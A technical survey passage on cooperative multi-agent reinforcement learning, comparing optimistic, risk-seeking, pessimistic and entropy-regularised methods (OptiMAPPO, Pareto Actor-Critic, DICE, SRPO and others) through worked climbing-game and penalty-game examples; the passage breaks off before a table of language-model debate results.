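Distributed Q-learning fails here. It values row 2 and column 2 at 14 and action 1 at 11, so the team settles on (2, 2) and earns 7 on average. Hysteretic learners have a milder version of the same fault. If α′ is a tenth of α and the partner always plays column 2, row 2's value settles at 12.7, still above 11. FMQ does better because its bonus multiplies the 14 by how often it occurs. Against a random partner, row 2 yields 14 one time in six, which gives the same bonus as yielding 7 one time in three.

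In a harder variant, every cell has two possible rewards, with the same averages as before. Wei and Luke found that no existing algorithm solved it completely. They tuned each algorithm separately for each game, and LMRL2's best settings show how much forgiveness each could bear:

| Climbing game | Best θ | Plays of an action before it takes in half its low rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No random rewards | 10,000,000 | 3,920 |
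| Random reward at (2, 2) | 1,000 | 2,090 |
| Random rewards everywhere | 10 | 1,170 |

In a ranking of seven algorithms by how many runs found the best joint action, distributed Q-learning came first when no rewards were random, fifth when one cell's reward was random, and fourth when all rewards were random. LMRL2 came fourth, second and first in the same three cases, and ordinary Q-learning came sixth in all of them. Algorithms next to each other in these rankings may be statistically tied, but the overall pattern fits the worked example.

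Random transitions cause the same problem, since a lucky move to a good state raises an action's value just as a lucky reward does. Using deep networks doesn't remove the problem. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied decaying temperatures to deep Q-networks, which learn values with a neural network and replay stored experience. In object-carrying tasks, some with random rewards, its lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic agents to reach the optimal policy.

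### Clipping the advantage

Zhao and colleagues brought optimism to policy gradients with a change of about one line. Their method, OptiMAPPO, is MAPPO with every advantage A replaced by

max(ηA, A), with 0 ≤ η ≤ 1

The leak η sets how much a bad outcome counts. At η = 1 the method is ordinary MAPPO. Zhao and colleagues normally use η = 0, which sets all negative advantages to zero. An action's probability then falls only when other actions gain probability, never because of the action's own bad outcomes.

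With both agents uniform in the climbing game, V is −3.44, and the average advantages change as follows:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, ordinary | −2.89 | −2.22 | 5.11 |
| Agent 1, clipped | 5.96 | 6.63 | 5.11 |
| Agent 2, ordinary | −2.89 | −4.22 | 7.11 |
| Agent 2, clipped | 5.96 | 4.63 | 7.11 |

Clipping moves row 1 from last place to second, which keeps the first action viable, but neither agent ranks it highest. If both agents follow the average clipped gradient in tiny steps, agent 1 drifts towards row 2 and agent 2 towards column 3. Action 1 becomes rare, agent 2 then moves to column 2, and the team still ends at the payoff of 7.

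OptiMAPPO nevertheless finds the 11 in experiments, and PPO's own limit on each update may explain why. With ε = 0.2, an action earns nothing further once its probability has risen by a fifth, so the favourite can't take everything and the runner-up grows too. Suppose both agents maximise this objective exactly in each round:

| After round | Agent 1's probabilities | Agent 2's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
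| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.04, 0.48 |

Action 1 is second-best for both agents at first, and both play it almost half the time after two rounds. By then it has the highest clipped average for each of them, and the team goes on to reach the payoff of 11. This is only a plausible account, because real training uses samples and doesn't maximise the objective exactly. Zhao and colleagues also clipped advantages in an actor-critic method without PPO's limit, and its results improved on a simulated robot. Running that version on the climbing game would test the explanation.

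Clipping helps much less once a team has settled. If the agents earn exactly 7 every time, (1, 1) is the only cell with a positive advantage, and they benefit from it only if both try action 1 in the same round. If each tries it in 1 per cent of rounds, that happens once in 10,000. A round in which only one agent tries it earns 37 points less than usual, and these rounds pull V down to 6.27. The 7 then has a positive advantage of 0.73 in 98 per cent of rounds, so the clipped update strengthens action 2. If both agents play only actions 1 and 2, in the same proportions, each must play action 1 more than 45 per cent of the time before the clipped update strengthens it, compared with 47 per cent without clipping. This kind of optimism therefore has to be in place from the start of training.

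In an ordinary policy gradient, the critic's estimate V is a baseline and doesn't affect the average direction of the update. With clipping, only outcomes above V contribute to the update. If V is too high, the actor learns nothing from even fairly good outcomes, and if it is too low, the update reinforces mediocre ones.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is a fixed point of the clipped update, meaning that the gradient is zero for a team already there. This guarantees very little, because the gradient is zero for any team that always plays the same joint action. Each agent then samples only one action, and its advantage is zero. The proposition is equally true of the joint action with a reward of 7, and even of one with a reward of −30. It doesn't establish that the team would return to the optimum after a small disturbance, or that it would get there from an ordinary start.

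### OptiMAPPO's results and the leak

OptiMAPPO reached the best possible scores on the matrix games, 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game for every penalty down to −100. MAPPO had done so only in the penalty game with k = 0. Luck in sampling must play some part in the penalty game, because with k = −100 and uniform policies, action 2 still has a higher clipped average (20.4) than the other two actions (16.5 each).

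Across 19 tasks, OptiMAPPO beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest. Eleven of the tasks come from Multi-agent MuJoCo, which splits the joints of a simulated robot among several agents. On Humanoid Standup, where 17 agents must make a simulated body stand up, the baselines' returns swung widely during training, while OptiMAPPO's rose much more steadily. OptiMAPPO generally learned more slowly than the baselines at first on these tasks because it discards the information in every bad outcome.

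OptiMAPPO also beat FACMAC on all nine tasks where Zhao and colleagues compared them. Each task divides control of one robot (an ant, a walker or a half-cheetah) among agents, and each robot is divided in three ways. OptiMAPPO scored 6,104 to FACMAC's 308 on the ant with two agents, and 6,983 to 3,483 on the half-cheetah with six. The two methods differ in almost everything besides optimism, so these gaps don't measure its effect. The comparison with MAPPO isolates that effect better, because OptiMAPPO kept MAPPO's hyperparameters.

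Even on the robot tasks, better coordination may not explain all of OptiMAPPO's gain. PPO-CMA, an earlier single-agent method that Zhao and colleagues mention, also removes or reverses negative advantages. It does so because PPO can prematurely narrow the range of actions it tries, and the change led to better final policies with no partners involved. Some of OptiMAPPO's gain could also come from preventing this narrowing. Training one agent to control all the joints, with and without clipping negative advantages, would show how much.

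In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, OptiMAPPO matched or beat the baselines on all six layouts. On the layout where one HAPPO agent made all the deliveries, the two OptiMAPPO agents learned to circle the kitchen together.

Zhao and colleagues varied the leak η on two tasks. On the half-cheetah with six agents, returns improved steadily as η fell from 0.8 to 0.2. On the Overcooked layout, even η = 0.8 did as well as full clipping. The climbing game needs a much smaller leak. With uniform policies, row 1's average advantage falls below row 3's once η exceeds about 0.1. A task with heavy penalties may therefore need almost complete clipping, which is also the setting most vulnerable to random rewards. If the 7 in the climbing game is replaced by 14 or 0 with equal probability, and the team earns 7 on average, the true advantage of (2, 2) is zero. But each 14 gives it an advantage of 7,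 and full clipping raises the −7 from each 0 to zero, so its clipped advantage averages 3.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards can mislead their method and leave the remedy to future work.

Optimistic value learning also lets overestimates build up, a problem that OptiMAPPO mostly avoids. A deep Q-network computes its targets from its own estimates of the next state, so an overestimate there spreads to the values of earlier states. Ordinary training corrects overestimates when rewards are lower than predicted, but a hysteretic network makes those corrections slowly. In two Overcooked layouts, Zhao and colleagues found that the most optimistic hysteretic network had the highest estimated values and the worst performance. OptiMAPPO clips only the advantages used to update the actor. Its critic still learns the ordinary average return from fresh data, so optimism doesn't build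 up in the value estimates.

### Optimism as a taste for risk

Clipping treats a small disappointment and a disaster alike. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a smoother kind of optimism from the theory of risk. In a one-step game, their agents maximise

V = (1/β) log E[ exp(βr) ]

instead of the average reward E[r]. The risk parameter β > 0 sets the degree of optimism. As β approaches zero, V approaches the ordinary average, and as β grows, V approaches the highest reward that the current policy can produce.

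There is an equivalent definition that explains the name "optimistic value function". V is the best average reward that any joint policy π̂ could earn after paying a charge for differing from the current policy π:

V = max over π̂ of ( E[r under π̂] − KL(π̂ ‖ π) / β )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agents evaluate their current policy as if the team could improve on it somewhat, and a larger β reduces the penalty on this imagined improvement. The imagined policy may correlate the agents' actions, although their actual policy is a product policy. Zhang and colleagues would have preferred to restrict the imagined policy to product policies too, but the restricted problem is generally intractable.

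In the resulting policy gradient, each joint action has the weight exp(βA) in place of its advantage A. As with MAPPG's exponential weights, a very bad outcome then counts for almost nothing. An agent ranks its actions by the average of exp(βQ) over its partners' current policies. For the climbing game with a random partner, the table converts these averages back into rewards by taking the logarithm and dividing by β:

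| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, β = 0.1 | 3.01 | 2.59 | 1.96 |
| Agent 2, β = 0.1 | 3.01 | 0.21 | 3.99 |
| Agent 1, β = 0.2 | 6.03 | 4.50 | 2.26 |
| Agent 2, β = 0.2 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 4.26 |

At β = 0.1, agent 1 already prefers action 1, but agent 2 still prefers action 3. Agent 2 switches at about β = 0.125, so at 0.2 both agents prefer action 1. If every reward were ten times as large, a β one tenth as large would have the same effect.

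Optimism makes the poor equilibrium easier to avoid but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among deterministic joint policies, the stationary points of their objective are exactly the Nash equilibria, which include (2, 2). When an agent in the climbing game chooses between actions 1 and 2 at β = 0.2, it prefers action 1 if its partner plays that action more than 31 per cent of the time. With ordinary averages, the threshold is 47 per cent.

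In tasks with many states, each agent can learn its optimistic values without seeing its partners' actions. It keeps a quantity Z(s) = exp(βV(s)) and averages exp(βr) Z(s′)^γ over the samples for each of its own actions. (The published recursion for Z omits a factor of β. In a continuing task this multiplies Z by the same constant in every state, so the ranking of actions survives, but the numbers can become enormous.)

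This learning rule is exact only if the same joint action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The optimistic value function applies the exponential to the agents' choices and takes ordinary averages over the environment's randomness. A learner that sees only its own action can't tell its partners' choices from that randomness, so it becomes optimistic about both. In the climbing game with a random partner and β = 0.2, replacing the reward of 7 at (2, 2) with 14 or 0 at equal probability raises row 2's score from 4.50 to 6.95. Row 1 scores 6.03, so agent 1 then prefers the wrong action.

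Zhang and colleagues first tested exact updates on a small grid with a good but risky meeting point and a worse, safer one. The ordinary method ended up mostly at the safe point, and the optimistic method mostly at the better one. They then tested the sampled version on a task where two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the middle, with ten runs per method:

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
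|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The means rank as hoped, but the new method's is only 1.3 per cent above ordinary Q-learning's, and its lead over hysteretic learning is smaller than the spread between runs, so this task doesn't show that the new method is better in practice. The grid results are better evidence, but they cover only the case where the agents can compute everything exactly.

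### Assuming that partners will do their part

An algorithm that sees all the agents' actions during training can avoid confusing luck with coordination. Pareto Actor-Critic, from *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learns a value Q for each joint action. When it updates an agent, it ignores what the partners actually did and assumes that they would have picked the actions with the highest Q:

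advantage of aᵢ = max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − V(s)

In the climbing game, agent 1 therefore compares 11, 7 and 5, as in distributed Q-learning. Unlike in distributed Q-learning, it still compares these values when rewards are random, because the critic averages the 14s and 0s at (2, 2) into a 7 before the algorithm takes the maximum. The comparison doesn't depend on the partners' current policies, so action 1 looks no worse even when they strongly favor action 2.

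Pareto Actor-Critic found the best joint action in the climbing game with two and three agents and in the penalty game. Its success in the penalty game is surprising because actions 1 and 3 both have a best case of 10, and nothing in the objective makes the agents choose the same one. A Q-learning version with the same optimistic assumption often chose mismatched actions there and received −100. The paper's explanation is that the learned policy network settles on one of the two optima. MAPPO also found an optimum in this version of the penalty game, although it scored only 50 out of 250 elsewhere. The actor-critic methods here had an entropy bonus that started large and shrank slowly, which may have helped, so the penalty game score isn't clear evidence for the optimistic assumption.

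The results on larger tasks are more convincing. In Boulder Push, the grid game with a penalty for pushing alone, Pareto Actor-Critic had the highest return, although its returns were negative for the first half of training because its agents kept attempting the joint push. In a foraging task with two agents, a joint attempt to collect food earns a reward of 1 and a failed attempt brings a penalty of 0.6. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant that needs less computation scored well above zero.

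Most of the computation goes into the maximum, which covers every combination of the partners' actions. With seven agents and six actions each, every agent's update must search 46,656 combinations. The variant that needs less computation approximates the joint value with terms for single agents and pairs of agents, which makes the search manageable. It ran on StarCraft maps with up to nine agents, but it missed the best joint action in the three-agent climbing game. The paper suggests that pairwise terms can't represent a reward that needs three agents at once.

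The critic can also become too optimistic, since its targets assume ideal partners in future states as well. In the foraging task, a critic whose targets used only one step of real rewards before making this assumption overestimated returns and learned a worse policy. Using 2, 5 or 10 steps removed the problem. Longer returns don't address the risk from hidden information, however. The maximum uses the full state, which the partners may not see. If only one agent knows which of two doors is safe, the maximum assumes that its partner will also open the right one, even though the partner may have no way to know which it is.

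### Optimism only in exploration

Optimism can also guide exploration without changing how a team evaluates the results. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds a second network fᵢ for each agent to VDN or QMIX. These networks are trained through their sum, with full weight on outcomes that exceed its estimate and a small weight on the rest. When an agent explores, it samples an action from a softmax over fᵢ instead of uniformly at random. The main networks learn as usual, and the agents use only those after training. Weighted QMIX instead builds optimism into the main value estimates.

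Optimistic exploration helps because the main value estimates depend on how often each joint action appears in the data. In a common test game that gives a reward of 8 when both agents play action 1 and −12 when only one does, QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action at −7.76 and VDN estimated it at −3.48. With optimistic exploration, both methods estimated it at 7.8 and chose that action.

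The paper proves that each optimistic estimate converges to the best return its action can achieve if the partners have some fixed chance c of playing their matching actions. On average, the gap shrinks at least as fast as (1 − cα)ᵗ, where α is the learning rate and t is the number of times the agent has tried the action. This result supports optimistic updates, but the guarantee is weak for large teams. For seven agents who pick among six actions at random, c is 1 in 46,656, so with α = 0.1 the gap is guaranteed to halve only after about 320,000 tries. The proof also assumes that each agent receives its own share of the reward, whereas the real networks learn only from the team's total.

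In predator-prey, QMIX with optimistic exploration learned to hunt at a penalty of 4 for a lone attempt, where plain VDN had failed. With ordinary random exploration, noise added to the values or a curiosity bonus, QMIX got a return of zero. The optimistic versions also won more often than plain QMIX and VDN on nearly all of six StarCraft maps. These wins are weaker evidence for optimism, because the optimistic versions also compute their targets with an unrestricted joint value function.

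In predator-prey, the optimistic networks gained their full influence over exploration within 20,000 steps, while the exploration rate took 200,000 steps to fall to 5 per cent. This order matters because if exploration had faded first, the better joint actions would have been too rare in the data to change the main values.

### Choosing the degree of optimism and lowering it

How much optimism a team needs depends on how far its partners' mistakes pull down a good action. For the climbing game with a random partner, the thresholds are:

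| Setting | Neutral value | Most optimistic value | Both agents prefer action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic ratio α′/α | 1 | 0 | Below 0.14 |
| Leak η in OptiMAPPO | 1 | 0 | Never, from averages alone |
| Risk parameter β | 0 | Very large | Above 0.125 |

Updates usually need to give bad outcomes less weight in larger teams, because some agent is exploring more of the time. If each agent independently explores in 5 per cent of steps, at least one agent explores in about 10 per cent of steps in a team of two and 40 per cent in a team of ten.

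Randomness in the environment limits how optimistic the updates can safely be, and it is easy to measure. If the team's policies are frozen and made deterministic, and the same joint actions are repeated many times from the same state, any spread in the returns comes from the environment. If there is almost no spread, strong optimism is fairly safe. If the spread is as large as the difference in average return between the joint policies being compared, an independent learner can overvalue an action whose high returns came from luck rather than coordination, and a critic that sees all the agents' actions is a better choice.

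Starting with strong optimism and then reducing it, as lenient learning does, makes sense. Reducing it too early sends the team back to the safe actions, while reducing it too late gives lucky outcomes more time to shape the policy. In the climbing game, both agents should be choosing action 1 more than 47 per cent of the time before the updates become neutral. In larger tasks, logging how often the team completes the risky joint action can help decide when to reduce optimism.

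The clearest sign of too much optimism is a value estimate that stays well above the returns the team earns. Objectives such as the entropic one are meant to exceed the average return, so they need a separate, ordinary critic for this comparison. Poor returns early in training are a weaker sign, since Pareto Actor-Critic lost reward for half of its training on Boulder Push before it succeeded. A more direct check is to continue training the policies with neutral updates. If the average return rises as the agents move to different actions, optimism was keeping them at a joint policy that looked good only because of occasional lucky returns.

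## When pessimistic or conservative updates help a team escape, and when they hold it in place

Papers use "pessimistic" and "conservative" for several techniques. Some lower the value estimate where data are scarce, some limit how far a policy moves in one step, and some make an agent guard against its partners. No direct evidence shows that any of these alone gets a team out of a poor joint policy in a penalty game, though they may seem safer than optimistic updates, which can reinforce an action because of a lucky reward rather than good coordination. In the climbing game, the cautious techniques tend to keep a team at the payoff of 7 or push it lower.

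### What caution does at the payoff of 7

An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value the critic has overestimated. To guard against this, many methods, including MAPPG, train two critics and use the lower estimate. But for a team at (2, 2), (1, 1) is among the joint actions with the least data. Its reward is only 4 higher than that of (2, 2), so subtracting more than 4 for uncertainty makes it seem worse than (2, 2).

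Small policy steps protect against moving too far on data that describe an older policy. PPO's clipping and HATRPO's step limit both serve this purpose. If both agents at (2, 2) shift a probability x from action 2 to action 1, the expected reward is

7 − 74x + 78x²

This falls to about −10.5 and doesn't return to 7 until x reaches 0.95. Small uphill steps can't cross a valley that wide. Small steps are more useful when the update already favours a better action. For example, PPO's clipping may keep the agents sampling action 1 long enough for OptiMAPPO to find the payoff of 11.

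Risk aversion protects an agent against partners who don't do what it expects. A common version values an action at

−(1/τ) log E[ exp(−τr) ]

where the average is over the partners' actions and τ > 0 sets the degree of aversion. This is the risk-seeking objective with its sign reversed, so bad outcomes now count for more than good ones. Suppose each agent in the climbing game plays its favourite action in 98 per cent of rounds and each of the others in 1 per cent. At τ = 0.06, the small chance of a −30 is enough to make agent 2 leave column 2 for column 3, and agent 1 then leaves row 2 for row 3. The team goes back down the path it climbed, from 7 through 6 to 5. In the extreme case, each agent considers only the worst reward an action can bring. Those are −30, −30 and 0 for both agents, so both choose action 3.

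### Where pessimistic multi-agent PPO gets its guarantee

One pessimistic method does come with a proof that it reaches the best joint policy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present a version of PPO for cooperative teams and then a pessimistic variant of it. (They are not the group behind OptiMAPPO.)

The pessimistic variant learns from samples that a fixed distribution generates, instead of the team's own play. Such data may leave many values uncertain. For each agent, the method therefore looks for the value function f that minimises

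f(s₀, π) + λ E(f, π)

The first term is the value that f gives the current policy π in the starting state s₀. The second, E, measures how badly f fits the observed rewards and transitions compared with the best available fit. So among functions that fit the data about equally well, the method picks one that gives π a low value in s₀. The weight λ grows with the number of samples, which makes a good fit matter more. Each agent's policy then shifts gradually towards actions with high values under f.

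With N agents, K rounds of updates and n samples, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most of the order

N/(1 − γ)² × √(log |A| / K) + C/(1 − γ)² × (d log(nLR/δ) / n)^(1/3)

Here |A| is the number of actions per agent, d is the number of features in the value function, L and R limit the size of the learned parameters, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term shrinks with more updates. The second shrinks with more data, but halving it takes roughly eight times as many samples.

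The bound depends on data coverage through the constant C, which compares the value function's errors in the situations that the best joint policy would visit with its errors on the samples. The data need to cover only the best policy, which is a milder condition than covering every policy, but data from a team stuck at (2, 2) don't meet it. If the samples contain almost no plays of (1, 1), C can be very large, and the bound guarantees nothing useful. Zhao and colleagues assume a simulator that can try any joint action, so they can choose a sampling distribution that includes the rare ones.

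The global guarantee comes from letting each agent's policy depend on the actions of the agents before it, not from pessimism. The paper first proves global convergence for the ordinary version, which uses the same conditional policies but has no pessimistic step. With exact updates, that version's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. In the climbing game, agent 2 sees that agent 1 has played row 1 and can learn to answer with column 1. Row 1 then leads to a payoff of 11, so agent 1 has a reason to choose it. The paper's problem setup describes a product policy, but its algorithms use conditional policies, and the proof depends on them. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that must choose without seeing each other's actions, with or without pessimism.

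The paper's only simulation compares the ordinary method with independent policy gradient in a game with two agents and two actions each, and it doesn't test pessimism either. The independent learners lingered near a poor stationary point, and a larger step size helped them leave it after about 3,000 iterations. If anything, this is evidence against using small steps to escape.

### A pessimistic objective that keeps policies random

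*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (Markowitz and Staley, 2023) uses "pessimism" in a different sense. Its method, COPG, changes the size of PPO's updates for good and bad actions as PPO reuses a batch of data. It replaces the probability ratio in PPO's objective with the logarithm of the action's new probability and keeps the same clipping limits. This multiplies PPO's gradient by the old probability divided by the new one.

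COPG's first update on each batch is therefore identical to PPO's, but later updates differ. Once a good action has become 10 per cent more likely, COPG's next push towards it is 9 per cent weaker than PPO's. Once a bad action has become 10 per cent less likely, COPG's push away from it is 11 per cent stronger. Policies shift towards good actions more slowly, so they stay more random for longer.

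In tests on simulated robots, COPG kept its policies more random (higher entropy) than PPO did and reached higher final rewards. It also beat PPO on navigation tasks with randomly placed obstacles, where it matched or slightly beat TRPO, the single-agent method that HATRPO extends. On a benchmark of ten robot-arm tasks learned together, it clearly beat both. Markowitz and Staley ran five seeds for each single task and three for the multi-task benchmark.

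All of these experiments have a single agent, so they show that COPG can keep one policy from settling too early, but not that it helps several agents change their actions together. In the climbing game, the first update from a uniform start still favours action 3 for both agents. At (2, 2), a lone attempt at action 1 has an advantage of about −37, and COPG lowers the probability of trying it again faster than PPO does. OptiMAPPO instead ignores negative advantages. Keeping a policy more random is a separate change from reducing the effect of failed attempts on it, and the climbing game requires the second.

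### A proof for strong entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards randomness directly. For an agent that plays action a with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy of an agent with two actions is highest when it plays each with probability 1/2 and zero when it always plays the same one. Adding w times each agent's entropy to the team's return discourages the agents from committing to one action, and a large enough w can remove poor equilibria from the objective.

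*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* proves this for a decentralised actor-critic method. Its bonus gives each local state a fixed weight instead of weighting states by how often the team visits them. The main condition is that the bonus outweighs the curvature of the return, which means w × ω must exceed L, where ω is the smallest state weight and L is an upper limit on that curvature. The regularised objective (the return plus the bonus) is then strongly concave in the policies, so it has one peak and every uphill path leads there.

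The theorem also assumes that agents' influence on one another fades with distance, that the system mixes quickly under every policy, and that the critic's parameters stay bounded. It further requires every agent to play every action with at least some fixed probability δ throughout training. Under these conditions, the expected gap between the final policy and the best regularised value shrinks geometrically, down to a floor set by sampling and approximation errors. The rate is proportional to δ², so convergence can be very slow if the agents almost stop playing an action.

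The two-action game that pays 2 for matching on a, 1 for matching on b and 0 otherwise shows what the bonus does. The objective becomes

1 − p − q + 3pq + w( H(p) + H(q) )

The term 3pq creates the two peaks. Each entropy term curves downwards by at least 4w, so the whole objective is concave once 4w ≥ 3. At w = 3/4 there is a single optimum, where both agents satisfy

3p − 1 = w log( p / (1 − p) )

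The solution is p = q ≈ 0.91. A team that started at b ends up mostly playing a, but its expected reward is 1.66 instead of 2 because the agents still mismatch in about a sixth of rounds.

This game doesn't need concavity, because the poor equilibrium disappears once w exceeds about 0.32. At w = 0.33, both agents play a in 99.8 per cent of rounds at the only optimum, for an expected reward of 1.99. But moving from b to a is slow at that weight, because the slope is almost zero when each agent plays a about an eighth of the time.

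The bonus reduces the team's reward much more when mismatches are penalized. If the penalty is 10, concavity requires w = 5.75, and at the single optimum each agent plays a only 74 per cent of the time. The expected reward is then about −2.7, far below the reward of 1 at the poor equilibrium.

A strong entropy bonus can even make the worst policy optimal. In the paper's three-state example, the worst policy is for agent 1 to choose its two actions with equal probability, which also gives the highest entropy. When w is at least 8/9, this policy is the only optimum of the regularised objective. The theorem holds for that objective, whose maximum need not be where the reward is highest. The paper calls the bonus a remedy rather than a universal fix.

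### Lowering the bonus afterwards

Starting with a strong bonus and then reducing it works in the two-action game. As w falls from 3/4, the optimum moves steadily from 0.91 towards 1, and the reward towards 2. It also works in the three-state example, where the worst policy becomes unstable below w = 8/9 and any small disturbance sends agent 1 towards a better policy.

Where a team ends up depends on the path that the equilibria follow as w, the weight on the entropy bonus, falls. With the bonus, the agents settle at a quantal response equilibrium, which *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) defines for agents that each maximise their reward plus a bonus on their own entropy. In a one-step game, each agent at this equilibrium plays a softmax of its actions' average rewards divided by w, so w is also called the temperature.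 Garrido-Merchán points out that the equilibrium is unique when the temperature is high enough.

*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces heterogeneous-agent soft policy iteration, which evaluates the joint policy with the entropy bonus included and then improves the agents one at a time. The paper proves that this method converges to a quantal response equilibrium. The temperature determines how many such equilibria there are and the return each one gives.

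In the climbing game, the objective becomes concave at w = 19.5. If the team starts there and follows the equilibrium as the bonus shrinks, its policies change as follows:

| w | Agent 1's probabilities | Agent 2's probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28, 0.31, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.27, 0.45 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 0.16, 0.39, 0.45 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 | 0.00, 0.43, 0.57 | 4.9 |
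| 2 | 0.00, 0.89, 0.11 | 0.00, 0.55, 0.45 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.73, 0.27 | 6.7 |

The path ends at (2, 2), worth 7. At high temperatures, the agents respond to nearly random partners, against whom action 1 has a poor average payoff, so the team moves away from it. By w = 5, a second equilibrium has appeared, in which each agent plays action 1 about 84 per cent of the time and the team earns 7.9, but the team has almost stopped playing action 1. Raising the bonus for a team at (2, 2) and lowering it again takes the team along the same path and back to 7.

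The results are more encouraging in the penalty game. With k = −100, a team at (2, 2) earns 2. When a bonus of only w = 0.5 is added, each agent plays actions 1 and 3 in a little under 1 per cent of rounds. If agent 1 plays row 1 slightly more often than row 3, column 1 becomes riskier for agent 2 than column 3, so agent 2 shifts towards column 3. That makes row 1 safer for agent 1, and the shifts reinforce each other until the team reaches (1, 3) and earns almost 10. The penalty helps here because it pushes the agents to specialise. This can't happen in the climbing game, where agent 1 has no second way to reach the 11.

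This calculation uses exact averages, but it may explain why MAPPO found an optimum of the penalty game in the Pareto Actor-Critic experiments, where its bonus started large and shrank slowly, but got stuck in other studies. Running MAPPO on the penalty game and varying only the bonus would test this.

Garrido-Merchán recommends testing a team trained with a bonus by measuring how much agents could gain by deviating in the original game, without the bonus. Otherwise, an agent may seem to have no better option only because the bonus rewards it for acting randomly.

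### Entropy regularisation for teams of language models

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that solve problems together. It argues that such teams are unstable because several ways of working together are each self-consistent, and nothing determines which one the team adopts. For example, one model may start dividing up the work while another expects a debate. DICE adds an entropy bonus, whose weight can differ between agents and situations, that is meant to leave only one equilibrium.

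The paper's smallest example is a game with a shared payoff of 1 if both agents choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and 0 otherwise. It has three equilibria at low temperatures and only one above about 0.261. Just above that temperature, each agent chooses L about 97.5 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff is 0.95. The paper's general condition guarantees a single equilibrium only at temperatures of 0.425 or higher, and at 0.425 the expected payoff has dropped to about 0.75.

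In this game the surviving equilibrium is close to the better of the two conventions, but the theory doesn't guarantee that. Xie and colleagues prove that the limit as the temperature falls to zero is an equilibrium of the original game, and in the climbing game that can be the one worth 7. Their bound on regret (the total return lost during learning) also compares the team with the selected equilibrium instead of the best joint policy. The paper also wrongly describes fully cooperative games as having no coupling between agents, which would mean that any positive temperature leaves one equilibrium. The L and R game is fully cooperative, but it has three equilibria until the temperature reaches 0.261.

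DICE has two versions, which normally use one coordinating model and three executing models. DICE-PC leaves the models unchanged and learns to choose settings for them, such as how randomly they generate text. DICE-FT fine-tunes the models with a clipped PPO-style objective and an entropy bonus. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than comparable methods that control prompts, and DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher than comparable fine-tuning methods.

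Xie and colleagues checked the uniqueness condition directly only in a text version of the card game Hanabi, with two frozen models and a small trainable decision layer. The condition held after about 20 iterations, and learning then converged quickly. Without the bonus, learning kept oscillating. On the larger benchmarks, estimating the coupling between agents would have taken too much computation. The gains there show that the complete systems work well, but they don't establish that the teams had been stuck at a poor equilibrium or that entropy got them out.

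### Training for unfamiliar partners

Caution towards partners makes most sense when the partners will change after training. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) trains each agent against an adversary that stands in for its partners. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return but is penalized for departing from the partners' current behavior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent therefore prepares for plausible mistakes instead of every conceivable one. The paper's algorithm, SRPO, adds these adversaries to IPPO.

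Qu and colleagues consider games that combine a shared reward with a private penalty for effort, so one agent can free-ride on another's work. Suppose the team earns 1 if at least one of two agents works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. In one equilibrium, agent 1 works and agent 2 rests. If two agents that learned to rest in different training runs are then paired, neither works. A risk-averse agent allows for the chance that its partner will stop working, so it does some of the work itself. Qu and colleagues prove that, in symmetric two-player games of this kind, enough risk aversion rules out any equilibrium with more than a given amount of free-riding.

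They also prove that risk aversion can raise the shared reward. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1, and each is penalized for its own effort. Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of 1/3. The best force for the pair, counting both penalties, is 0.4. When the entropy weight is 1, the robots reach this force at τ = 1, and beyond that they push too hard.

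Neither result helps a team whose agents share one reward and have no private costs. The paper measures free-riding by the difference in the agents' costs, which is always zero in the climbing game, so there is no free-riding for the theorem to remove.

The experiments compare SRPO with IPPO for the same number of interactions with the environment. In a small version of Overcooked, each agent was penalized individually for moving and colliding. In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work. SRPO's agents both contributed, earned more reward, and did about as well with partners from other runs as with their own.

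In Tag, where two chasers share a reward for catching a runner, SRPO performed slightly worse with familiar partners, but its scores fell much less with an unfamiliar partner or runner. In the warehouse benchmark RWARE, Qu and colleagues trained policies with four robots and tested them with up to ten. SRPO matched IPPO with four robots and made more deliveries with ten, where IPPO's robots collided more often.

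The last experiment has pairs of language models debate school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The pairs combine Qwen models of different sizes, given in billions of parameters, and a problem counts as solved only if both models end with the right answer:

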